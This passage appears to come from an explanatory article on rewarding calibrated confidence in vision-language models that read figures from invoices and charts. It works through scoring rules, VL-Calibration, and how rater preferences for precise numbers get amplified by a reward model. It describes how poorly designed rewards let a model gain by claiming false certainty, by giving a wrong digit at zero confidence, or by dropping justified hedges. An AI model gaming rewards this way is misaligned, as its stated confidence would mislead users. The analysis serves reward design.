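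That threshold is reasonable for a novel but far too high for an invoice. The threshold would fall to about 34% with equal weight on precision and recall and the reported F1 of 0.685, and the total would get a tag. A bookkeeper who loses half an hour to every wrong total would want a threshold much lower than that. A developer could set a separate weight for amounts, names and dates, since the same page may contain both prose and figures.

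### Rewarding a confidence figure

A reward can also apply to a percentage that the model states. Suppose the model gives a digit and a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. One simple rule adds *c* for a right answer and subtracts *c* for a wrong one. Another subtracts the squared difference between the confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives the average reward for three answers about the blurred 3:

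| Answer | Add or subtract c | Squared penalty only | Squared penalty, plus 1 if right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, with 60% confidence | 0.12 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| 3, with 100% confidence | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| 7, with 0% confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the stated confidence *c* is added for a right answer and subtracted for a wrong one, the model earns the most reward by claiming certainty whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. The squared penalty makes 60% the best confidence to state for the 3. On its own, though, it favors a digit that the marks rule out, because the model can answer 7 with 0% confidence and receive no penalty. The deliberate, tagged error works the same way. Adding a point for a right answer removes this incentive, and the honest reading then earns the most.

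For images, even a well-designed reward doesn't show whether a model is unsure of what it sees or of how it reasons. Xiao and colleagues (2026), who introduced VL-Calibration, point out that the usual methods train one confidence figure on whether the final answer is right. If a model reads the 3 as an 8 and then adds up the invoice correctly, the reward lowers its confidence without showing that the error was in the reading. Expectations from language can also outweigh the model's doubt about what it sees. VL-Calibration therefore separates confidence in seeing from confidence in reasoning. Yang and colleagues found that the retrained model's confidence became less responsive to changes in its answer, which suggests that the separation alone doesn't solve the problem.

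### When a reward model supplies the score

The rules so far score readings with a formula and a reference answer. When the score comes instead from a reward model trained on raters' preferences, a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model being trained. For example, people tend to see precise figures as more confident, so raters might choose "47" over "about 47" in 60% of comparisons, even when the hedge is justified.

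In the standard method, the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Here that is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then looks for high rewards while a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. If β is the weight of that penalty, the best policy changes the odds of the two answers as follows:

new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward / β)

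If the model originally hedged half the time and β is 0.1, the odds in favour of the plain answer become about 58 to 1, so the model would hedge in fewer than 2% of its answers even though four raters in ten preferred the hedge. If raters slightly favoured "about" instead, the model might write "about 47" even where the chart prints 47.

These figures are invented, but a developer can test a reward model the same way they would test raters. The reward model scores a reading with and without a hedge, on both a sharp and a damaged version of the same image. If the hedge raises or lowers the score by the same amount on both versions, the reward model is responding to the wording and not to the image.

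A reward model that can't distinguish blurred images from sharp ones can cause this even when the raters are sensible. Suppose raters prefer a plain answer on sharp images 80% of the time and a hedged one on blurred images 70% of the time, and the training data has equal numbers of each. The reward model will learn only that raters preferred the plain answer in 55% of all comparisons. With the same β and starting point, the trained model would give plain answers 88% of the time on both kinds of image, even though raters usually preferred a hedged answer on the blurred ones.
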